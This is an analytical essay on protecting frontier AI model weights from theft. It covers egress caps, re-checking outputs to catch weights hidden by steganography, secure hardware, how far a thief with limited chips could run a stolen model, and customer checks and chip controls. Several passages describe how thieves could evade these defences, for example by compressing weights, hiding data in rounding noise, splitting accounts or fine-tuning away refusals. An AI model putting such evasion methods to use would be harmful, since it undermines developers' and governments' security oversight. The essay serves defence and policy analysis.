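RAND puts the storage for leading models in the terabytes. If a data centre caps outbound data at 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who can use the whole allowance needs one day to take a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file, and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day raises that to 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which tested mainly small open models, reports that compression can shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. That would cut the 100 days to between one and about six. A developer therefore has to base its cap on the size of the smallest usable copy rather than the original file.

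The extra days help little unless somebody notices the theft before it finishes. If the security team has a 2 per cent chance of spotting the theft each day, a one-day theft goes unnoticed 98 per cent of the time and a 100-day theft only 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). But RAND notes that most intrusions by well-resourced, patient attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, which suggests a much lower daily chance. At 0.1 per cent a day, a 100-day theft would go unnoticed nine times in ten. The cap itself can raise the chance of detection, because a thief in a hurry pushes traffic up to the limit and sets off an alarm.

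The cap can't go below what honest users need. An answer of 1,000 English words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes a day leaves room for more than 1.6 million answers. That would be generous for a research team, but a public service also sends images and audio. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic in and out of providers' data centres as often hundreds of gigabytes a day. This difference in traffic probably explains much of the "heated debate" about such limits among RAND's experts. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

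A developer can reduce the conflict by sending less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from each response before it crosses the boundary, or sending out only a summary of results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more radical design, in which the most capable model answers only short, strictly limited questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user. Ordinary language compresses better than weights do, so tightening the cap can hurt users less than it hurts a thief.

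In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary egress controls in place, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, among more than 100 security measures. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic says the work also forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which made it better at detecting intruders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes in a footnote that Anthropic enforces the limits in its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder who took control of the network equipment could presumably raise the limits. The footnote also cites some evidence that OpenAI has taken similar steps, though fewer details are public.

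Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on outgoing data that software cannot change. In their design, the machines that handle weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This would make it difficult to train one model across several sites, which they list as an unsolved problem. They warn that the limit only works while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a small model of 30 gigabytes could leave in three days.

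The cap also has to cover the total outflow from all copies of the weights. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each has its own cap of 10 gigabytes a day, together they can send out 100 gigabytes a day. A cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, using the model through a stolen account or distilling it from ordinary answers.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre does even less to protect the research ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned the methods could save years of work without copying any weights.

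### Re-checking the model's answers

A thief can try to avoid detection by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting this by re-checking a sample of the answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. The draw depends on a starting number called the seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should produce almost the same answer every time. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check how likely it is that the model produced those tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and the changes show up in the check. Checking takes less computation than writing, because a model can process a finished text in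 one pass instead of token by token.

Two honest runs still differ slightly because chips do not always round numbers in the same way. An intruder can hide a little data in these differences. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much, using four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. On the largest, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, which slowed the theft by a factor of at least 200. At about 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

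These results hold only if the intruder does not control the checking server, which needs a true copy of the weights and the right seeds. The model's answers must also be the only way data can leave, which requires a separate outflow cap. The scheme offers no protection if someone steals a backup or gets into the machines on which developers build the model. The 200-day figure is for an uncompressed file, and the tested models were far smaller than the leading ones. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, under 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. The amount of honest output flagged could differ by up to a hundredfold between the two, and a security team that gets too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

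One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, which reported a prototype of the idea in October 2026. The prototype runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's update gives no figure for how much data could still get past the checks.

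### Hardware that never releases the weights

Caps and checks slow down a thief who can read the weights. A better defence would be a machine that runs the model without letting anyone read its weights. Banks already protect their cryptographic keys this way with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but has no command for handing it over. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI, which would accept a prompt and return an answer while the weights stayed inside.

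A partial version, called confidential computing, already exists. A chip with this feature decrypts data only inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring Irregular business.

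With such hardware, the owner would need to keep only a small key secret instead of an enormous file, as Kerckhoffs advised. A thief who copied only the encrypted weights could not use them without the key. But if the key also leaked, changing it would not secure the stolen copy, because the old key would still decrypt it.

Today's chips are not secure enough. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a separate processor, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Current products also lack a defence against an intruder who combines permitted operations to extract data. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so an AI developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

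### Whether assuming a breach weakens prevention

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so there is good reason to put prevention first. People who do so would rather spend scarce money and engineers on SL4 and secure hardware than on plans for the aftermath. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the riskiest models developers use internally should at least be protected against leading state services, because these models are often the most capable and may lack safeguards. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

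Another worry is that companies will use the assumption of a breach as an excuse. A company that has told lawmakers for years that theft is inevitable will find it easier to explain a theft. Strong security is also expensive and slows researchers down, and RAND found that its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and culture.

Anthropic's security record is ambiguous. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects by four and a half months and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It argued that general hardening would do more good sooner, which is reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid the harder task would make the same argument. By October it had built test versions of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon,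 but it had not put the same effort into physical security.

Defenders of zero trust reply that it adds internal limits while keeping the perimeter defences. The SL5 draft, for example, combines an isolated network, guarded buildings and vetted staff who enter the most sensitive areas in pairs with a cap that should hold "even if other mechanisms are bypassed or detection fails". A cap, a checking server and a secure chip all exist to stop the weights from leaving, so the objection that zero trust is soft on prevention has little force against any of them.

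The objection has more force against plans for what happens after a theft, because these do compete with prevention for money. RAND left such plans out of its study, though it called them important. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that they are cheap enough to have as well. How much more to spend on such plans depends on a question that divided RAND's experts. If SL3 measures can stop every attacker, most of the money should go into completing them everywhere. If nothing can stop the most capable states, the last few layers of defence only delay a theft, and preparing for one deserves much more of the money. There is too little public evidence to settle the question, and a wrong guess in either direction would have serious consequences.

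Planning for leaks could give developers an excuse for weak security. Engineers can't fix this because it is a problem of incentives. If a law accepted a good response plan in place of good security, developers would have a reason to choose whichever was cheaper. Legislators can avoid this by requiring both, and by making developers with weak security liable for a theft however well they respond.

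## What a thief can do with stolen weights and limited chips

A thief who has copied a model's weights still has to pay for the chips to run them each time the model answers a question. If that cost is high enough, the stolen file is worth much less than the work that went into it, and lawmakers could reduce the harm from a theft by limiting the thief's access to computing power. How well this works depends on the deployment scale a harm requires, meaning how many copies of the model must run at once and how much work they must do. Limits on computing power work better against harms that need millions of copies than against those that need only one.

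### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why stolen weights can be less useful to a thief with few chips. For several years developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power, or compute, for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The weights stored the benefit of that training, so anyone who stole them got it without repeating the training. Then unnamed employees at leading developers reported that bigger training runs were bringing only modest gains. At about the same time OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it reasoned for longer first. Longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer, and a thief has to supply that compute.

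Ord supposes that training compute levels off at roughly the amount behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while developers spend 100 times as much compute on each answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says had been falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost for anyone using the model on the scale of today's leading models.

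An appendix to the essay puts this into a formula. Leaving out the refinements that developers make after pre-training, it comes to:

total compute ≈ (N × D) + (d × N × I)

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model are N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Training then takes about 10²⁵ units of compute and each answer about 10¹⁵, so 10 billion answers take as much compute as training. A thief who generates that many answers with stolen weights has saved half the total compute. If each answer uses 100 times as many tokens, the same 10 billion answers take 10²⁷ units, and the theft saves only about 1 per cent of the total.

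The formula gives a very different result for a thief who wants one answer. Even with 100 times the reasoning, a single answer takes a hundred-millionth of the compute that training would, so the theft saves almost all the training compute. Ord makes this exception in the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). That version also raises the assumed plateau to about the level of GPT-5 and claims only that securing weights becomes "somewhat" less valuable. Someone who wants help in obtaining a chemical or biological weapon needs excellent performance on a few tasks and can use a lot of compute on each. Inference scaling adds to this danger, because more models can reach the necessary level with enough reasoning. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference.

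Ord values the weights at what the thief would otherwise have spent on training. Comparing computing costs leaves out what thieves gain from running the model unsupervised. Most thieves could never train such a model, and the developer would not sell them unrestricted use of it at any price.

Running a stolen copy may also cost less than buying the official service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, so it kept about 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs. A thief who ran Claude as efficiently as Anthropic does would pay about 15 cents for a dollar's worth of use. Few thieves could match that efficiency, but they could be much less efficient and still save money. In the first half of 2025, the year Ord's essay appeared, Anthropic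 kept only 12 cents, so even an equally efficient thief would have saved little.

### Whether training has levelled off

Ord's conclusion holds only if training compute stops growing, or at least grows much more slowly than inference compute. If developers keep increasing training compute, the weights themselves become more capable and more useful to a thief.

Anthropic's spending does not look like a plateau. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year before. Spending on customers slightly more than doubled, but its share of the total fell from at most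 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent, whereas in Ord's scenario it would have risen.

The filing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The large category includes experiments and staff use of Claude, and staff use is inference. Anthropic also says customers wanted more compute than it had, so with more chips it would presumably have spent more on serving them. A company whose compute budget grows this quickly is also always paying to train a model that has no customers yet.

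Evidence about the models themselves is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including letting models use more compute for each answer, but that more compute for the initial training still helps.

Inference bills can also rise because models now take on larger jobs, which use more compute just as they would take a person more hours. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes this point and argues that most recent progress probably did not come from an unsustainable rise in inference. In a related essay, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3 per cent of what a human would cost, and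 that this share has not risen. If so, a thief's bill can be nearly all inference and still be small. A gang that would have paid hackers $100,000 could get similar work for about $3,000.

Ord's reply concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises his more recent position in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He holds that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference provides, which would make it a very compute-intensive way to put ability into weights. Epoch AI finds his framing useful but considers the data thin. The plateau is still a forecast, and in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord himself expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026.

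Developers can also use inference to make better weights. They let a model reason at length, then distill its best answers into a new model that no longer needs the long reasoning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned the game by repeating this cycle for 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human, when it could search through possible moves. Without any search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player, and a thief could have taken that ability by stealing the weights. Ord doubts that anyone can yet say whether the cycle will work as well for language models, but if it does, his argument about theft would reverse.

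### The smallest machine that runs a stolen model

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is a convenient stand-in for a stolen model because it has about a trillion weights and anyone can examine it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Nvidia's recent chips can run it. Epoch AI warns that closed models may be built quite differently, so the results are only a guide to what a thief could do with Claude or GPT.

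The weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory. A trillion weights stored at four bits (half a byte) each take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of this memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so three chips can hold the model with 58 gigabytes to spare. Two of the newer GB300 chips are enough, since each has about 288 gigabytes. The spare memory holds the data the model keeps for each conversation. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 280 megabytes, so three GB200 chips have room for around 200 of them.

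Speed depends on how fast the chips can read that memory, because they reread the weights for each token they write. One GB200 is rated to read 8 terabytes a second, and Epoch AI found that real systems reach about 30 per cent of the rated speed. At that rate three chips read 500 gigabytes in about 0.07 seconds and write roughly 14 tokens a second. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about two hours. A lone user might get faster answers, since Kimi uses only some of its weights for each token.

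AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So the smallest machine costs roughly $100,000 to buy, and much less to rent for a week.

### How many copies can run at once

All the copies on one rack share a single set of weights in memory, so a "copy" here means one conversation or one agent at work. The number that can run at the same time is:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

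Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack of 72 chips generates about 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,560 per chip, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, assuming each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, one rack, which works as a single large server, can run about 11,400 copies of the model (400,000 ÷ 35).

Agents get through far less, because they carry a long record of their earlier work and the chips have to process it. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and only 500 million with 128,000. Applying the same proportions to the single rack gives these numbers of copies:

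| Chips | 8,000 tokens of input | 25,000 tokens of input | 128,000 tokens of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (one rack) | 11,400 | 3,400 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 159,000 | 48,000 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 15.9 million | 4.8 million | 400,000 |

These figures are accurate to perhaps a factor of ten. The last column assumes that the chips reprocess all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, but an agent that keeps its record in memory between steps avoids much of that work. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a new benchmark that replays real coding sessions, because agents run for hundreds of turns and older tests did not resemble this. The choice of model also matters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents with leading models, but billions with efficient open ones.

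Ord's argument is relevant to how much work these copies can do. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to finish a task, each copy finishes 1 per cent as many tasks in the same time. A thief with 1,000 chips and 4,000 long-running agents would then get as much done as 40 agents of an equally able model that did not need the extra reasoning.

### Which harms a limit on chips would reduce

A thief needs two or three chips to get a few answers to one dangerous question. Companies have already sold millions of chips, and a limit would have to keep even those two or three out of his hands. The slow speed hardly matters, since someone planning a biological attack can wait two hours for an answer, or run 200 attempts side by side and compare them. The useful protections against this kind of harm keep the weights from getting out or make an attack difficult even for someone with good instructions,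 as controls on dangerous materials do.

Fraud needs many conversations, but most are short. One rack could hold conversations with more than 11,000 victims at once, so a limit on chips would have to be very tight to hinder a criminal gang.

Hacking falls in the middle. A single break-in may take little compute, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face over a weekend. A campaign against many targets takes more, because agents have to work on each target while keeping long records of what they have tried. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt on one target used 10 million tokens. At the long-record speed, one rack generates about 860 million tokens a day, enough to attack 86 targets, while 1,000 chips could attack 1,200. Holding the thief to one rack would cut the number of targets he could attack each day by a factor of 14. That would give defenders more time to repair the flaws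 he was using, but it would not protect the first company he attacked.

Running thousands of research agents takes far more chips, and a limit on chips works best here. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a set of predictions published in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI, each producing 500 words a second, or roughly 670 million tokens a second in total. On the long-record figures, that would take about 4.8 million GB200 chips, more than all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. The forecast assumes specialised chips and much more efficient software, so the real number would be lower. On the same long-record figures, a thief with 1,000 GB200 chips would get the output of only about 200 copies. If the research was into AI itself, the thief would also need chips for experiments,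 which probably account for a good part of that $5.93 billion at Anthropic.

Limiting a thief's chips limits how fast he can use stolen weights, but the weights do not expire. One rack running for a year does as much work as 100,000 chips do in about six hours. The delay matters a lot when the thief is racing somebody, such as to use a software flaw before its owner fixes it or to overtake a rival's research, but it matters little when he can wait.

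### Falling prices and smaller models

Any limit lawmakers choose will loosen over time, because each chip does more useful work every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the largest dataset of such prices and also found that prices fell very fast for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering tasks. Epoch AI's main objection to Ord is that inference may be expensive when an ability is new but does not stay expensive.

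A thief benefits from only part of this decline in prices. Better chips and software make the stolen model cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses all at once. Epoch AI credits this technique with raising throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and it would work just as well for stolen weights. But prices also fall because developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones, and those new models don't make the stolen one any faster.

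Epoch AI's *Data Insights* allows a rough estimate of the part that helps the thief. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw compute of its chips grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of compute ran about 1.8 times as many agents. If that continued, a fixed legal limit on compute would allow more than five times as much agent work after three years. Lawmakers would have to write regular reductions into the limit or let an agency lower it.

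Smaller models also weaken the case for limits by making theft unnecessary. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model for hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Stealing a leading model therefore gives a hacker a head start of about half a year over people who wait to download an equally capable one. After that, a limit that applied only to known thieves would do very little. To work, it would have to cover anyone who runs a capable model on a large scale, and cloud companies and chip sellers would have to enforce it. The gap could widen if developers managed to block distillation, since Zhipu is one of the firms that Anthropic accuses of it.

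In its analysis of the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. If that's right, chips will get more expensive to rent, and a thief will have to bid for them against companies with paying customers. The demand estimate is very uncertain, and Epoch AI expects developers to respond with more efficient models, which would ease the shortage.

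### Thieves who already own large clusters

Foreign states are the attackers most capable of stealing weights and the least restrained by limits on chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. This unit measures the computing power of different chips relative to Nvidia's older H100. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Smuggled chips are hard to count, but trade records also suggest smuggling: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

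One per cent of the median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, would be enough for a state to run a hacking campaign on a national scale. Even if each did only a tenth of the work of a GB200 chip, together they could run about 2,600 long-running agents.

Running a stolen model as widely as its developer does is much harder, even for China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If 660,000 is a third of China's total, it had about 2 million at the end of 2025. To match OpenAI's scale with stolen weights, a Chinese agency would have to take most of the country's chips from the companies using them, including those training China's own models.

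## Controls on inference at cloud providers, chips and hosted services

A law could help limit a thief's computing power by requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to find out who their customers are and what they are running. Such a rule can still work after a model's weights leak, because a thief without enough chips must buy or rent them to run the model. It can't stop a thief who already owns enough chips, unless the chips themselves contain some kind of check.

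### Thresholds that count only training

The best-known AI rules based on computing power set thresholds for the amount used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither of these rules, nor the UK's voluntary code, attaches a duty to inference.

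Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train it, so they never come near a training threshold. They may want to fine-tune their copy, training it a little further on new examples, perhaps to remove its refusals. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU's guidelines put duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant, while removing safeguards takes almost no computing power.

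Honest developers can also stay below the thresholds by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls roughly threefold each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. He would keep the thresholds as a first filter. They pick out the few companies whose models are most worth stealing, but a rule about deployment scale has to count something else, such as the number of chips a customer rents at once.

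### Customer checks at cloud companies

Some cloud companies rent out machines on which customers can install any software they like, while others run a model themselves and sell its answers. A thief who has a model's weights needs machines to run it on, so a know-your-customer rule aimed at such thieves would fall mainly on companies that rent out chips. Many of these companies never see what their customers ask a model.

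Under such a rule, a company that wanted to rent more than a set number of chips would first have to show who owns it, how it will pay and what the chips are for. The provider would record which machines the company used and when, and would check again if the company's use grew sharply. After a theft, investigators could ask every provider which new customers had started large inference jobs that week. Ansari traces the idea to a proposal by Egan and Heim, who wanted the US government to require such checks for advanced AI development. It suits training better than inference, because training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while inference can be spread across many small customers.

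It is hard to choose the number of chips at which a provider's duty to check customers should begin. If it started at 100 chips, a fraud gang could rent a 72-chip rack, enough for thousands of conversations at once, without any check. A thief who wanted 1,000 chips could open twenty accounts with 50 chips each. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, so opening twenty would not be very hard. Providers would have to link accounts that share a payment card or start work in the same minute. They would also have to share information with competitors, since the twenty accounts could be at twenty companies.

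Hosted services already check some customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for security professionals in February 2026 and extended the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams in April. Verified customers can get a model that refuses less security work. OpenAI may restrict that model where the company cannot see how people use it, for instance when it keeps no record of requests or customers come through another company's platform. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a related weakness. Hospitals and water utilities often cannot run such tools themselves, so OpenAI's plan relies on security contractors to reach them, and the contractors then have to do much of the checking. In April, outsiders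 used Claude Mythos Preview through such a contractor.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with dangerous abilities. The department had not finalized the rule by the start of 2026, and its reporting duty covered training, not inference. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, sending it to the Senate. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, the administration has since reportedly considered an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

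### Recognising a stolen model on a rented machine

Identity checks do not show a cloud provider which model a customer is running. A thief can rent machines through a real company with a clean record, so the provider would also need some way to recognise a stolen model.

The simplest way for cloud companies to detect stolen weights is to compare hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. The developer could send every cloud company the hash of the stolen weights, and each company could compare it with the hashes of the files its customers store. A leaked hash would do no harm, because nobody can rebuild the weights from it. But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, and a thief would probably compress the model to save money, which changes nearly every number.

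Comparing the weights directly works better. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so an altered copy stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. But the cloud company needs a sample of the developer's weights and permission to read its own customer's files. Giving samples to dozens of cloud companies would create new places from which the weights could leak.

An investigator could instead test the suspect model with unusual prompts to which the developer's own model gives characteristic answers, and see whether the suspect model gives the same ones. Fine-tuning can change those answers, and it can cost little. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undermine a model's safety training. A thief who knew the prompts could train the copy to respond differently, so the developer would have to keep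 them secret, but they are easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs recommended for secrets. A match would not prove theft, because a model distilled from Claude may give some of Claude's characteristic answers without anyone having copied its weights.

Ansari thinks the best answer to fine-tuning is to verify which model is running. In a method called attestation, a chip measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. Any change to the model changes the measurement. Attestation can confirm that a machine runs an approved model, but a fine-tuned stolen model shows up as unknown, as does everyone else's fine-tuned model.

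To catch stolen models with an approved list, a cloud company would have to refuse every model that was not on it. By 2025, according to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and many of its users were making new variants. A thief could also register a stolen copy as a variant of an open model. A narrower rule could require only customers who rent thousands of chips to show where their models came from. There would be few enough of these customers for an investigator to look at each one.

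Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud company to recognize stolen weights. If a thief rents a machine that has it, the machine hides the stolen weights from the company just as it would hide a developer's weights from an intruder. A law that encouraged confidential computing to prevent theft would also need to require attestation, or the cloud company could no longer tell what its largest customers run.

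### Checks built into chips

A thief who runs stolen weights on chips he bought has no cloud company checking him, so any control has to be built into the chips. Gomes collects proposals for such controls, including chips that report their location and chips that run slowly unless their software passes attestation.

A trusted server can check that a chip is nearby by timing its reply. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,350 kilometres away, would take at least 43 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

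A check of this kind would address smuggling, which today relies on false paperwork. Gomes cites a December 2025 case in which the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used falsified shipping documents to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power in China. If that estimate is roughly right, inspectors who rely on documents are missing nearly all smuggled chips.

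Location checks need a penalty for chips that stop responding, since a smuggler can disconnect them. A manufacturer could impose a mild penalty by withholding repairs and software updates. It would be much more effective to build chips that stop working without a fresh digital licence every few months, but foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust a chip that an American company could turn off. Neither approach would reveal what a chip was running, so someone running stolen weights in a permitted country would pass the location check.

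A usage cap would limit deployment scale more directly. A chip might run at full speed only for software on an approved list and at a tenth of the speed for everything else. A thief with 1,000 chips would get the output of 100 running at full speed. The approved list raises the same problem with lawful variants as one at a cloud company.

All these checks depend on the secrecy of the keys that sign the chips' reports. Ansari notes that a state could attack the keys or the systems that verify them. If a manufacturer's master key leaked, forged reports would look genuine, and the manufacturer might be unable to replace keys built into chips already sold. Designers could limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that breaking one chip exposes only that chip. Features that need new hardware also can't help with the millions of chips already sold.

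The main US proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require export-controlled chips to have some means of verifying their location and require sellers to report diverted chips. Neither chamber had passed it by the start of 2026. Industry support for chip controls may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says OpenAI reportedly now backs a bipartisan push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

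Critics doubt that chip controls work at all. A commentary in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. The narrowing is limited evidence against the controls, since nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with unrestricted access to chips. Smuggled chips probably helped them too, which is a reason to verify where chips are.

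### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly stop a hosted model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, but whether it counts as one is a legal question.

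The government's order restricted foreigners' access to the models, but Americans lost access as well. With better customer checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but only by asking every user for proof of nationality. Checking the company that held the account would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign employees of American companies.

The suspension worked because the models ran on machines that Anthropic controlled or could instruct. If someone had already stolen the weights of Mythos 5, the same order to Anthropic would not have stopped the thief's copy. It could even have made matters worse by cutting off lawful customers, including those using the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. A government that learns of a theft therefore has to consider whether the people the stolen model could harm need access to the original, and may want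 to widen that access for defenders.

The government would still have had some power over the copy. It could have ordered American cloud companies to cut off anyone running Mythos 5, and asked its allies to do the same. But such an order does little unless the companies have customer records and a way to recognise the model, because they need to know which customers are running it. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from models whose weights the developer has published, but only at the right chokepoints.

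### Ansari's taxonomy

Ansari's study, dated September 2026, attempts to list every control of this sort and judge how ready each one is. Of the twenty mechanisms it covers, six monitor what a model is doing, for example by counting the tokens in each request. Seven, including attestation, verify that the monitoring is truthful. The other seven enforce limits, for example by capping a customer's requests or suspending a service.

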